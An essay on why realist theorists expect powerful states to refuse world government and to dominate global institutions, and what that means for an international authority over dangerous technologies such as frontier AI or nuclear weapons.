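# Why powerful states resist world government, and what this means for an international authority over dangerous technology

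## World government, anarchy and the realist objection

A world government would be a single political authority over all states, able to make and enforce law. Proposals for one go back to antiquity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts, Dante argued in the early fourteenth century for a universal monarch who would judge disputes between lesser rulers, and after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki atomic scientists lobbied for a world federation that would control atomic energy. The best-known objection comes from realism, the school that explains world politics by the power and security interests of states. Realists hold that no global institution can act independently of the interests of states strong enough to defy it. If they are right, the objection also bears on the more modest idea of an international body with binding powers over one dangerous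 technology, such as frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time).

### How far an institution can overrule a state

Global institutions differ in how far they can overrule a state. Global governance, as the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter uses the term, is at the weak end. It means collective organisation and regulation "without coercion". She describes regulators, judges and legislators from different countries sharing information and aligning their rules, but a government that dislikes the result can ignore it.

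World government is among the strongest forms of international authority. Richard Falk, a legal scholar who does not favour it, listed its minimum requirements: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some form of central leadership.

An international authority over dangerous technology falls between world government and anarchy, because it has binding powers over states in only one field. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has defended a general scheme of this kind, in which states keep final authority over some matters and a world body, with its own means of enforcement, has final authority over others. The European Union is a partial example. Philpott (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, notes that many member states no longer govern their currencies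 or trade policies alone, and run them together with EU authorities under EU law. So states do sometimes give up final authority, but these states have kept control of their own defence, the field closest to a dangerous technology.

How much a state gives up to an international institution depends on whether the institution can overrule it on a matter it regards as vital, so counting the fields the institution controls can be misleading. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". That is only one field, but a state that gave up control of it would have little left to defend its independence in any other. At the other extreme, the political scientist Alexander Wendt has described a world state that would keep national armies and need no single leader.

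### Sovereignty, anarchy and great powers

Philpott defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command and be obeyed, which is different from the power to make someone do what they otherwise would not. Sovereignty also means that other states recognise they may not interfere. The difference between authority and power matters here because a treaty can give an institution the right to command a state without giving it any means of making that state comply.

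If every state is sovereign, no authority stands above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. Realists take much of their picture of life without government from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, but he thought leagues between states were both lawful and "profitable for the time they last". Hedley Bull and others of the "English school" describe a society of states that has rules even though no one governs it.

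The word "anarchy" still needs care. Donnelly (2015), in *The discourse of anarchy in IR*, examined 145 books published between 1895 and 1978 and found that anarchy was rarely a central concept in them. It became one only in the 1980s, and scholars have yet to agree on a definition. Donnelly also argues that the effects attributed to anarchy have other causes as well. That is a good reason to use the word only to mean that no authority stands above states, and to demonstrate any effects of anarchy rather than assume them.

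States are legally equal but differ greatly in strength. A great power is a state so strong that others cannot force it to obey without fighting a major war.

### The security dilemma

Much of the realist case rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Realists therefore do not need to assume that states are aggressive. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a vicious circle in which groups that live side by side with no higher organisation gather power to escape the power of others, which frightens the others into doing the same.

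*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates the dilemma with Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British government saw it as a weapon against Britain. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer the country, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the British often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy. Householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states seldom have such a harmless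 way to protect themselves.

Two states that are both content with the status quo may still find it hard to agree to stop competing, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors. Each state knows that the other's peaceful government may be replaced by one that is not. This is one form of the commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit an advantage it gains later.

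Another obstacle is that each government sees the choice only from its own side. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but be no less secure. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. An authority with power over both railways could have proposed that option.

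The security dilemma is more severe when a state would lose more by holding back while its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed over whether the United States was in that position when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Jervis adds that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has either to join a larger and more secure unit or to arm heavily and suspect everyone. A very dangerous technology therefore strengthens both the case for a common authority and the temptation to race, and the security dilemma alone does not determine which will prevail.

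### Classical and structural realism

Classical realism developed in the 1930s and 1940s in reaction to liberals' hopes for the League of Nations. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that people who appeal to the interests of all mankind are pursuing their own, and that the powers already on top are the ones that favour international peace. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) became a standard textbook, traced conflict to a lust for power in human nature. This is a weak foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* objects that no observation or experiment could establish such a drive. The French scholar Raymond Aron asked whether Napoleon, Stalin and Louis XVI had all pursued the same foreign policy. He wrote that this proposition, if one insists on it, is "incontestable, but not very instructive".

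Structural realism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), explains the behaviour of states by anarchy and the distribution of power rather than by human nature. Waltz took his model from microeconomics and compared states to firms, with survival as their basic interest. Because no one else will protect them, all states have to perform the same tasks, and they differ mainly in how much power they have to do so. Cooperation is limited because each state is unsure what the others intend and worries about relative gains, meaning how much it gains from a deal compared with its rival. A bargain that makes both sides richer may still look bad to the side that gains less. Critics point out that Waltz expected the two-superpower world to last, but it ended about a decade later. Robert Keohane accepted that states are self-interested and used game theory to argue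 that institutions can still lead them to cooperate. Wendt denied that anarchy forces states to rely on themselves, and argued that they do so because of how they have come to see one another.

The structural version is the harder of the two for anyone who wants a global authority. Better leaders might remove the obstacle if it were a lust for power, but if Waltz is right, even a cautious and well-meaning government would refuse such an authority because it could not rely on its rivals. His version is also easier to test, since it implies that states in similar positions will behave alike whatever their form of government.

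### Three claims inside the objection

Critics of world government argue that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Realists mostly argue that it is infeasible, which leaves open whether it would be good if it existed. Kant and Michael Walzer give reasons to think it undesirable. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a despotism and end in "the graveyard of freedom". Walzer fears uniformity, because he does not see how a global state could accommodate today's range of cultures and religions.

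Calling a world government infeasible is vague, because the plan can fail in several ways. The great powers may never sign a treaty creating it, they may sign and then run the institution for their own benefit, or they may sign and later disobey. Different evidence bears on each of these predictions.

**The consent claim** is that powerful states will not agree to create an authority able to bind them. Rousseau doubted that the sovereigns of Europe would ever form a federation voluntarily. A clear counterexample would be a great power that accepted an outside body's binding decisions in a field on which its security depends, with no veto and no easy way to withdraw. Permanent membership of the United Nations Security Council does not qualify, because each of the five permanent members holds a veto. The consent of small states does not qualify either, since they may have much less to give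 up. The European Union is only a partial counterexample, because the powers its members pooled were mostly economic.

Wendt, the main dissenter, argues that a world state is inevitable in the long run. He concedes that great powers may resist it most, but says they will lose the ability to insulate themselves from everyone else's demands as the means of violence spread to smaller states and groups. Because his claim is about the long-term direction of history, a refusal by today's great powers does little to refute it. The claim also offers little help to anyone who needs an authority soon. Daniel Deudney, whose work on destructive technology Wendt drew on, has since called the world-state solution impractical.

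**The capture claim** is that any institution will serve the powerful states that created it. Evidence against it would be an institution that repeatedly ruled against a powerful founder on something the founder cared about, and got the founder to comply. This claim is the easiest of the three to protect from refutation, because when a great power obeys an unwelcome ruling, a realist can always reply that obedience served its deeper interests. Aron's complaint then applies again. A fair test has to compare what the state wanted before the ruling with what it got. Comparing how the same rule affects strong and weak members also helps.

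**The coercion claim** is that no institution can enforce its rules on a great power without war. This problem already appears in the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 proposal for a permanent federation of European rulers, in which all the other members would take up arms together against any member that defied it. Joint action against a weak state would be policing, but if the state were strong, it would be the general war that the federation was meant to prevent.

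If enforcement means military force, the claim that great powers cannot be coerced is close to true by definition, because a great power is a state that others cannot force to obey except by a major war. The claim is worth testing for penalties short of war, such as lost trade or exclusion from something valuable. One well-documented case in which such penalties made a great power abandon a policy it wanted to keep would count heavily against the claim. Willing compliance would not, since a state that already wanted to follow the rule has not been coerced, but it would show that an institution can sometimes be useful without coercion.

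Rejecting one of the three claims does not require rejecting the others. A great power might sign a binding treaty and break it ten years later, which would refute the consent claim but not the coercion claim. The first two claims are also in tension, because a state that expects to control an institution has a reason to create it. Together, the three claims pose a dilemma for anyone designing an authority. The more it can bind powerful states, the less likely they are to join, and the terms that would persuade them to join tend to weaken its power over them.

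### Why a single-purpose authority meets the same objection

An authority over one technology requires much less of states than a world government does. It needs no global legislature or general disarmament, and states would still govern themselves in everything else. The realist objection might therefore seem correspondingly weaker.

The realist objection still applies to an authority limited to dangerous technology, because to be useful that authority must bind the states that lead in developing it. If a technology is dangerous in the hands of whoever develops it furthest, rules that reach only the countries without it do little to reduce the danger. The leading states are likely to be great powers, or states under the protection of one, and they may regard their lead as a large part of their security. Each realist claim then applies in a narrower form: the leaders may refuse to join, they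 may join on terms that freeze their lead and hold everyone else back, or they may join, come under suspicion of cheating, and prove too strong to punish.

Secrecy makes matters worse because a government that stops work on a weapon can be exploited by a rival that continues in secret. Jervis identifies this kind of exploitation, in which one party cooperates and the other does not, as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. An agreement therefore depends heavily on verification, the means by which parties check that others are complying. Good verification shortens the time that cheating can go undetected, but it does not provide a penalty once the cheating is discovered.

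### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory and game theory can show what follows if states have certain interests, and when rivals could still reach a deal, but showing that real governments have those interests requires evidence of how they behave. The failed 1940s plan for international control of atomic energy is only one case, but it is closely comparable because it concerned a dangerous new technology that a single great power then possessed. Inspection bodies for nuclear and chemical weapons allow a comparison of strong and weak states under the same institution. Statistical studies cover far more countries and years, but states choose which institutions to join, so good behaviour among members may only reflect which states were willing to sign. Experiments and opinion surveys measure what individuals choose or support when offered a central authority, which is only indirect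 evidence of what a government will do. Official responses to proposals for an international AI authority are the most direct and most recent evidence, but they consist partly of speeches and declarations, which commit a government to far less than a binding treaty would.

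## Why realists expect states to refuse a world government

Hobbes gave the best-known argument for why individuals need a government over them, but he did not extend it to states. His reason for not doing so is an early theoretical argument for the consent claim, and much of the later debate is about whether nuclear weapons have made that reason outdated.

### Hobbes on states and persons

In Hobbes's state of nature, even the weak can kill the strong, so everyone gains by obeying a common power that can protect them. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) restates this as a calculation in which death is the worst outcome, so a person can expect to do better under a state than without one. States are much harder to destroy than people, and their subjects are fairly safe. *Why a World State Is Unnecessary* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2018) recalls that Hobbes compared sovereigns to gladiators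 ready for combat, but thought they still protected their subjects' livelihoods, so ordinary people did not suffer as they would with no government. A state therefore has less to gain from a world ruler than a person has from a state.

The realist argument depends on states being less vulnerable than Hobbes's individuals, so better weapons could undermine it. Rousseau already thought that Hobbes had underestimated the danger of wars between states. People had taken precautions against private wars, he wrote, "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". Two centuries later John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, became the first realist to argue clearly that states would eventually have to give way to something larger. The political scientist Daniel Deudney developed the idea into a theory. He compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states now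 to eggs, because missiles fly over the frontiers that used to protect a state and a single attack can destroy it. As weapons become more destructive, states of similar strength lose more by fighting one another, and it makes sense to organise security over a larger area. On this view, states are now as exposed as Hobbes's individuals and have the same reason to submit to a common power.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had two answers to this argument, and Wendt accepts both. One is that the threat of retaliation will deter a nuclear attacker, which cannot expect to survive the war it starts, unless its leaders are suicidal. States may then prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

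Kavka's other answer is that Hobbes did not explain how people who distrust one another could create a government. Hobbes was trying to persuade people to obey a state that already existed, by warning them what life would be like without it. Until a common power exists, each person has to disarm without any guarantee that the rest will do the same. Even if they all disarm, the new power's soldiers and police still carry weapons, and no higher power protects them from each other. Hobbes could not appeal to the sovereign's authority to solve this, because he thought that authority depended on the monopoly of force that people were still trying to build.

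The argument from deterrence depends on deterrence continuing to work. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, points out that the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, although neither side's basic security was at stake. That is a good reason to doubt that deterrence will work forever. It is weaker evidence against the consent claim, which is about what governments will agree to. After the crisis, both superpowers tried to manage deterrence, and neither proposed replacing it with a common government.

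### Rousseau on taking the first step

Rousseau anticipated Kavka's point about beginnings in his comments on Saint-Pierre's federation, which applied Hobbes's contract to the princes of Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational. He wrote that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last forever, because the princes would learn from experience how much they gained by it. But they could not have that experience until they had founded the federation.

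Rousseau gave two reasons why states would never agree to a world government, though he did not separate them. The first is that society had corrupted people so badly that they could not see their true interests. His remedy was good government within each state, because well-governed states would have no cause for war and so no need for a world government. The second is that even a prince who saw his interests clearly would be foolish to disarm while his neighbours did not. As Rousseau put it, "to be sane in a world of madmen is itself a kind of madness". This second reason is close to the structural realists' position, and it holds even if every prince is sane, as long as each suspects that the others might not be.

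Rousseau concluded that only a revolution could establish a federation of sovereign states, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. European integration shows that he was wrong about the need for revolution, because governments built a political and economic union between France and Germany in stages and by treaty. Craig observes that seventy years earlier, people would have thought anyone who predicted such a union was insane.

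European integration stops short of Saint-Pierre's plan. Because the members kept control of their own defence, the European Union could not stop Britain from taking part in the Iraq war. Britain later decided to leave the Union, which Korab-Karpowicz takes as a sign that integration has limits. Small steps suit trade because a state that finds its partner cheating has lost some money and can stop trading. A small first step in disarmament is harder to find if even a few hidden weapons would give the cheater a decisive advantage.

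### The missing world community

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian and leading classical realist, thought that a world government would fail even if states signed a treaty to found it. In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), which Korab-Karpowicz summarises, he argued that a government's authority comes mainly from the community, whose members obey laws because these broadly match their own idea of justice. He thought advocates of world government were wrong to believe that authority came from law and force. *World Community and World Government*, an essay republished in 2021, also argues that governments presuppose a community, which they can perfect but cannot create. Niebuhr feared that a world government without a community's support would have to rule by authoritarian means.

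Hans Morgenthau agreed, writing that a world state without a world community would be "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". He explained how a community keeps the peace. A citizen belongs to several groups at once, such as a church, a region, a party and an occupation. These groups divide people along different lines, so people rarely give their whole loyalty to one side of a quarrel. People also need to expect something like justice from their society. Without these conditions, Morgenthau thought, no state can keep the peace, however strong it is. He cited Quincy Wright's research on 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, 28 percent of which were civil wars.

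Wright's figures show that having a government does not guarantee peace, but not that a world state would suffer more war than separate states do, since almost three quarters of the wars he counted were not civil wars. A fair comparison would also have to include the wars that governments prevented, which no count of wars can include. Korab-Karpowicz has a better argument. He cites the partition of India and the break-up of Yugoslavia as evidence that separate states can be less dangerous than one state holding hostile groups together. But both separations were themselves terribly violent, so they are hardly clear evidence for either side.

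The main reply to Niebuhr and Morgenthau is historical. Craig describes the history of states as one of warring groups with different cultures and ideologies coming together in larger units. Korab-Karpowicz answers that usually one group defeated the others and imposed its culture on them, and that people who united by agreement were already much alike. I find this a strong answer to anyone who hopes for a peaceful route to world government, but it also weakens Niebuhr's claim. If conquerors imposed a common culture, then governments have sometimes created communities, though by methods few advocates of world government would accept.

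Realists and advocates of world government both cite the union of the American states to support their case. Morgenthau used it to argue that a community must exist before a state can, because in his view there was an American people before there was an American state. The former colonies shared a language, a religion and a national heritage. Korab-Karpowicz adds that they had been sovereign more in name than in fact, and had exchanged British rule for that of the union. They also had outside enemies, having just fought a war against Britain, whereas the world as a whole has none.

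Deudney draws a more hopeful lesson from the American founders, whom he admires for dividing power so that the states restrained one another without submitting to a master. He thinks a world republic could do this more easily because it would have no outside enemies. Governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no such excuse. This is a fair answer to the fear of tyranny, but it does not give states more reason to consent, because a common enemy was one of the reasons the American states united. In Wendt's account, the nearest substitute for an enemy is a shared memory of disaster. He thinks memories of the two world wars helped to unite Europe, and that a regional nuclear war might do the same for the world.

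The argument from community is weaker against an authority over one technology, because people around the world could accept common rules about, say, enriching uranium without sharing a general idea of justice. Morgenthau himself did not think that every institution had to wait for a world community. He took up the scholar David Mitrany's "functionalist" idea that states become more closely tied as they cooperate on practical matters, and he valued the United Nations agencies as a way to build those ties.

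### The struggle to control the centre

Kenneth Waltz argues in *Theory of International Politics* that states will not hand their security to a central agency unless it can protect them. The agency needs more power when states are stronger and threaten one another more, but that power also gives each state more reason to fight for control of it. Waltz concluded that the prospect of world government "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war". His objection would apply even if a world community existed. Scheuerman, in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, notes that Morgenthau never accepted Waltz's conclusion, though he too worried about civil war.

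Waltz also expected a world government to pursue its own interests as an organisation, at the expense of states' freedom. This is partly an argument that world government is undesirable, but it also gives states a reason to refuse one. A state that doubts a world government would be impartial is less likely to give up its own means of defence.

Unlike the argument from community, Waltz's argument applies almost as strongly to an authority limited to one technology. A body that held the world's only nuclear weapons would be about as valuable a prize as a world government, however narrowly its charter defined its mandate.

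Deudney proposes arms-control institutions that bind states to restrain one another, with no single body in command, so that the centre is not worth capturing. The system would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need an army like an ordinary state's. He calls it "negarchical", to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy, and says it would protect people from their rulers as well as from nuclear war.

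Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, asks who would run the order that Deudney proposes. Deudney wants it to be liberal, and in a 2012 paper with John Ikenberry he called on the United States to use its power to spread liberal principles. Craig argues that only the United States could lead the creation of such an order, so Russia and China would see it as American rule and refuse to join. If they stayed out and kept their weapons, the liberal members would need to keep their own weapons under central command to defend themselves, which would leave the world much as it is today. The United States could try to gain such a lead in nuclear weapons and missile defence that its rivals had to give in, but this would risk nuclear war, and success would produce the hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid.

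In later work Deudney dropped the emphasis on liberalism and proposed an arms-control regime so important that even the strongest states would depend on it for their security. Craig asks in reply whether the United States would give up its weapons to a regime dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. He adds that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so the regime would need enough power to find them and stop anyone from building more, which would make it look much like a state.

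That last objection seems to me the stronger one, because it holds whichever country leads. The charge of American domination depends on the United States being far ahead of everyone else. But if several powers were equally strong, each would still have to consider which of the others might come to control the regime.

Craig thinks that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war can remove the danger of nuclear war for good, and that the great powers should agree to one before such a war happens. It would have to be strong enough to disarm them all without any of them dominating it. Craig does not treat this as hopeless, but he leaves open what bargain the great powers would accept. On Waltz's argument, they would find one hard to reach because the power a world state needs to disarm everyone is what makes it worth dominating.

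### Herz and Morgenthau in the nuclear age

Classical realists were often more open to global reform than their successors. Herz devoted many of his writings to a growing "universalist" outlook that challenged the system of separate states. Morgenthau came to see a world state as the only sure protection against nuclear war. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament amounted to creating a world government, since anything less would let states cheat. By the early 1960s he was writing that the threat of nuclear war called for all nations to merge their sovereignty into a single state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

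Historians disagree about how much Morgenthau's view changed. Craig says that he abandoned an earlier, categorical rejection of world government when thermonuclear bombs and long-range missiles arrived. Scheuerman finds the goal already in the 1954 edition of *Politics among Nations*, which described a world state as out of reach for the present but something that anyone who cared about human survival should work towards. On either reading, nuclear weapons persuaded the most influential American realist of his time that the system of separate states was obsolete. By 1960 he had also endorsed a narrower proposal, an international agency with extensive authority over nuclear energy and the production of nuclear weapons, which he thought indispensable to human survival.

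Morgenthau was convinced that a world government was necessary but could not see how to create one. He argued that states arm because they are competing for power, so the United States and the Soviet Union would have to settle their contest before they could disarm, and negotiation alone would not settle it. The West could have disarmed on its own and conceded the contest, or tried to conquer the Soviet Union and impose a world state, but he found both options unacceptable. Bertrand Russell, who was equally convinced of the need for a world government, at one point accepted the logic of conquest and argued for war.

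Speer, one of Morgenthau's critics, called this position confused. In a passage that *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* quotes, he complained that Morgenthau described a world even harsher than Hobbes's and then proposed to escape it by gradual steps, as if it were John Locke's milder world. Speer was right about the gradual steps, because Morgenthau never explained how rivals who could not trust each other would take the first one. But the view that survival depends on a world state and that nobody knows how to create one is consistent, though very bleak.

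### From "necessary" to "possible"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument from necessity in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), extending it to any dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make devastation almost certain unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible harm, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use any destructive technology they could get.

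Bostrom's version is broader than Morgenthau's because it includes dangers from individuals as well as from states. A technology that let almost anyone destroy a city would require much more intensive policing, which national governments might provide separately if all of them were able and willing. A weapon that gave a strong advantage to whichever state struck first would require some authority over the states themselves. Only this second kind of danger leads directly to the problem realists describe.

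Neither version shows that such an authority is possible. Even if our survival requires a world authority, we may fail to create it. Proving that it is necessary might make governments want it more, but Rousseau's and Kavka's obstacles arise even among governments that already want it, because each would still be afraid to go first. Deudney says that technology is making a common authority more useful, and claims at most that states will probably form one.

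Wendt tries to close the gap by adding a second force to the fear of war. He argues that people and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights and a standing of their own. Those denied it keep struggling, and denying it also harms those who do so. Following Hegel, Wendt adds that they get little satisfaction from the respect of people they do not respect. Under anarchy, states can pursue the struggle by violence, and their competition makes weapons steadily more destructive. The growing harm from war pushes enemies to accept each other's sovereignty, then to give up war between themselves, then to promise to defend each other, and finally to submit to an authority that can enforce the promise.

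The last stage is the one that matters for the consent claim. If states already defended each other reliably, it is not obvious why they would also need to give up their sovereignty. Wendt replies that a sovereign state keeps the right to decide that outsiders no longer count, so their safety and recognition depend on its goodwill and are not secure. This explains well why weak states would want an enforceable system. To explain why great powers would want one, he relies mainly on the threat from others as weapons spread, but they could respond by strengthening their defences or trying harder to stop the spread.

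Wendt's theory is also very hard to test. He guesses that a world state will arrive in 100 to 200 years but says his argument doesn't depend on the date. He counts the long historical decline in the number of independent political units as evidence for his theory. He also counts the rise in that number during the twentieth century, when empires broke up, because the new states were gaining the recognition they would need before joining anything larger. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except perhaps death is beyond human choice. This criticism is awkward for Wendt because he made his name by arguing that anarchy is what states make of it.

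Relying on the historical trend poses a further problem. If Korab-Karpowicz is right that most large states grew by conquest, then nuclear weapons have largely closed off that route, since nobody can expect to conquer a state with a large nuclear arsenal and survive. These weapons make a common authority more useful, but they also leave agreement as the main way to create one, and agreement is hard to reach.

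### From "anarchy" to "impossible"

The absence of a world government does not alone show that one is impossible, though realists sometimes reason as if it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary realists treat this absence as an unalterable fact and the wars that follow from it as unavoidable tragedies. But Hobbes's individuals also live without a ruler, and if that were enough to prevent them from having one, there would be no states. Nor can the lack of a common government explain why the American states united when most groups of neighbouring states have not, since both began without a government above them.

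Realists expect states to refuse a world government mainly because states can survive on their own, cannot be sure that their rivals have disarmed, and fear that a rival would control the new government. All of these conditions can change. Deterrence might fail, inspectors might get better at finding hidden weapons, and rivals might settle their differences. The claim that great powers will refuse a binding authority while these conditions last is therefore more defensible than the claim that they could never consent to one. It is also much weaker, though the conditions may last for the whole period in which the authority would be needed.

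The end of the Cold War around 1990 partly tested one of these conditions, Morgenthau's view that the superpowers had to settle their contest before they could disarm. If the contest had been the only obstacle, the following years would have been a good time to create a strong international authority over nuclear weapons. Craig notes that none emerged and that the nuclear states went on relying on the fear of retaliation. Structural realists would predict that a government keeps its weapons after a rivalry ends, in case it starts again. Their prediction would also fit if the rivalry had only paused and Russia kept its arsenal because it expected the rivalry to resume.

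## Why realists expect global institutions to serve powerful states

Great powers have refused a world government, but they have often created weaker institutions. The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1920, and the victors of the Second founded the United Nations in 1945, each time to keep the peace among all states. Realists argue that strong states create these institutions because they expect to control them and can defy any that act against their interests.

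### Carr on the language of dominant powers

E. H. Carr wrote *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) against British and American liberals who believed that all nations share an interest in peace. He argued that a state that already has the territory and markets it wants can only lose by war, so it sincerely believes that peace is good for everyone. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Carr compared such a state to a ruling class that prays for domestic peace, which protects its position.

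Wilson (2009) explains in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis* that Carr applied this argument to collective security, disarmament and free trade. Collective security is a promise by all members to act together against any member that attacks another. The promise protects existing borders, so after 1919 it favoured Britain and France, which had drawn many of those borders and held large empires, even though it sounded neutral. Carr called their leaders' principles "the unconscious reflections of national policy", so he was not accusing them of lying. Mearsheimer (2005) quotes this phrase in *E.H. Carr vs. Idealism* as an example of Carr's realism.

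A principle can help states other than the ones that promoted it. A ban on conquest suited Britain, but it would have suited Ethiopia even more when Italy invaded in 1935. Wilson reads Carr as accepting that appeals to universal values were sometimes valid, and insisting only that they always served somebody's interests to some extent. That is a good reason to look for the interests behind an institution, but weak states may still gain from it.

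Carr concluded that the satisfied powers should make concessions to the dissatisfied ones, and he gave Hitler the benefit of the doubt. Wilson points out that Britain had abandoned appeasement of Germany before the book was printed. Carr's general point is sounder than his application of it. He argued that those who profit most from an international order can keep it in the long run only by making it tolerable to those who profit least. If so, the powerful can bend an institution to their own ends only so far before others try to overturn it.

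### Do institutions change anything?

Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) is the best-known modern statement of the capture claim. He defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and stresses that states must choose to obey them. He argues that the most powerful states create and shape these rules to keep or increase their share of world power. His example is NATO, the American-led military alliance. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but argues that the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union was the main reason war was avoided, and that the Americans used NATO to manage their side of that balance.

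This argument combines two separable claims. The first is that institutions reflect the distribution of power. The second is that they have no effect of their own, so states would have behaved in much the same way without them. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, largely accept the first and reject the second. They ask why governments would spend so much money and effort on institutions if these made no difference. Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more comforting theory. This answer is awkward for a realist, because realism is supposed to explain what governments do.

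Keohane and Martin argue that institutions change what self-interested states know and what they can credibly offer each other. A government that cannot tell what others intend may plan for the worst case, and so give up policies that would probably have served it better. Reliable information about, say, its allies' military spending lets it plan for more likely cases. Institutions can also help when several deals would leave every state better off but states prefer different ones, because an agreed rule can pick one deal and keep the disagreement from leaving them with none.

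Keohane and Martin's best evidence on security comes from the Falklands War of 1982, when the members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina in support of Britain. Martin's research found that the Community mattered mostly because it tied the sanctions to a separate argument about budget contributions, which gave the members something to trade. Outside the Community, Britain received significant support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States. The Americans waited until fighting had broken out, and Japan at first refused. The comparison suggests that the Community made a difference, although Britain's European partners may have been readier to help for other reasons. Keohane and Martin admit that clean tests are rare, because institutions seldom change while everything else stays the same.

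Mearsheimer's forecasts were also poor. In 1990 he expected NATO to weaken and perhaps dissolve without a Soviet threat, and in 1994 he wrote that it was unlikely to expand eastward in any meaningful way. By 2004 it had admitted ten formerly communist countries. These failures count against the idea that institutions simply follow the balance of power. They are much weaker evidence against the capture claim, because an institution can make a large difference and still serve powerful states. The United States led NATO's expansion and remained by far its strongest member. The Falklands case has the same limit, since there an institution helped a great power punish a weaker state.

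### Joining because the alternative has gone

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber disputed the idea that weak states must expect to benefit from an institution if they join it voluntarily. He argued that strong states can make others join without threatening them, simply by going ahead on their own.

Suppose a weak state values its present position at 5 and membership of a proposed institution at 3. It would refuse to join if it could keep its present position. But if the strong states create the institution anyway and divert their trade to one another, the value of staying outside falls to 1. The weak state then joins voluntarily, because 3 is better than 1, but it is worse off than before the institution existed.

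One of Gruber's main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After the United States and Canada signed a trade deal in 1988, Mexico had reason to fear losing sales and investment to Canada. In 1990 it asked for a deal of its own, although it had long avoided close economic ties with the United States. Gruber's account fits the timing, but Mexico's government also wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms hard for later governments to reverse. If that was its main motive, Mexico gained by joining, and the case does not support Gruber's argument.

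Gruber's mechanism matters for an authority over a dangerous technology because the founders could start without everyone's agreement. A few leading states could set rules among themselves and reserve chips, materials or know-how for states that accept the rules. This puts less pressure on a great power that can supply itself, because it can tolerate staying outside the institution. The mechanism therefore helps explain how strong states bring in weak ones, but does little to explain how one great power could bring in another.

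### Why a leading state may bind itself

G. John Ikenberry, a liberal scholar of international order, argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state sometimes has good reasons to limit its own power. A state that has just won a great war knows that its lead will shrink. It can take as much as possible from weaker states while it is still ahead, or it can offer them rules that restrain everyone, itself included. Weaker states value such rules because they fear that the victor will dominate or abandon them. In return, they accept an order that suits the victor and may outlast its lead. Ikenberry thought that democracies could make this offer more credibly because foreigners can watch their decisions and lobby their politicians.

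His main example is American policy after 1945. Ruggie (1995) supports him on the history, arguing that American policymakers pursued national interests but also had institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed these aims at every turn. That opposition would be odd if the institutions had been mere instruments of American power.

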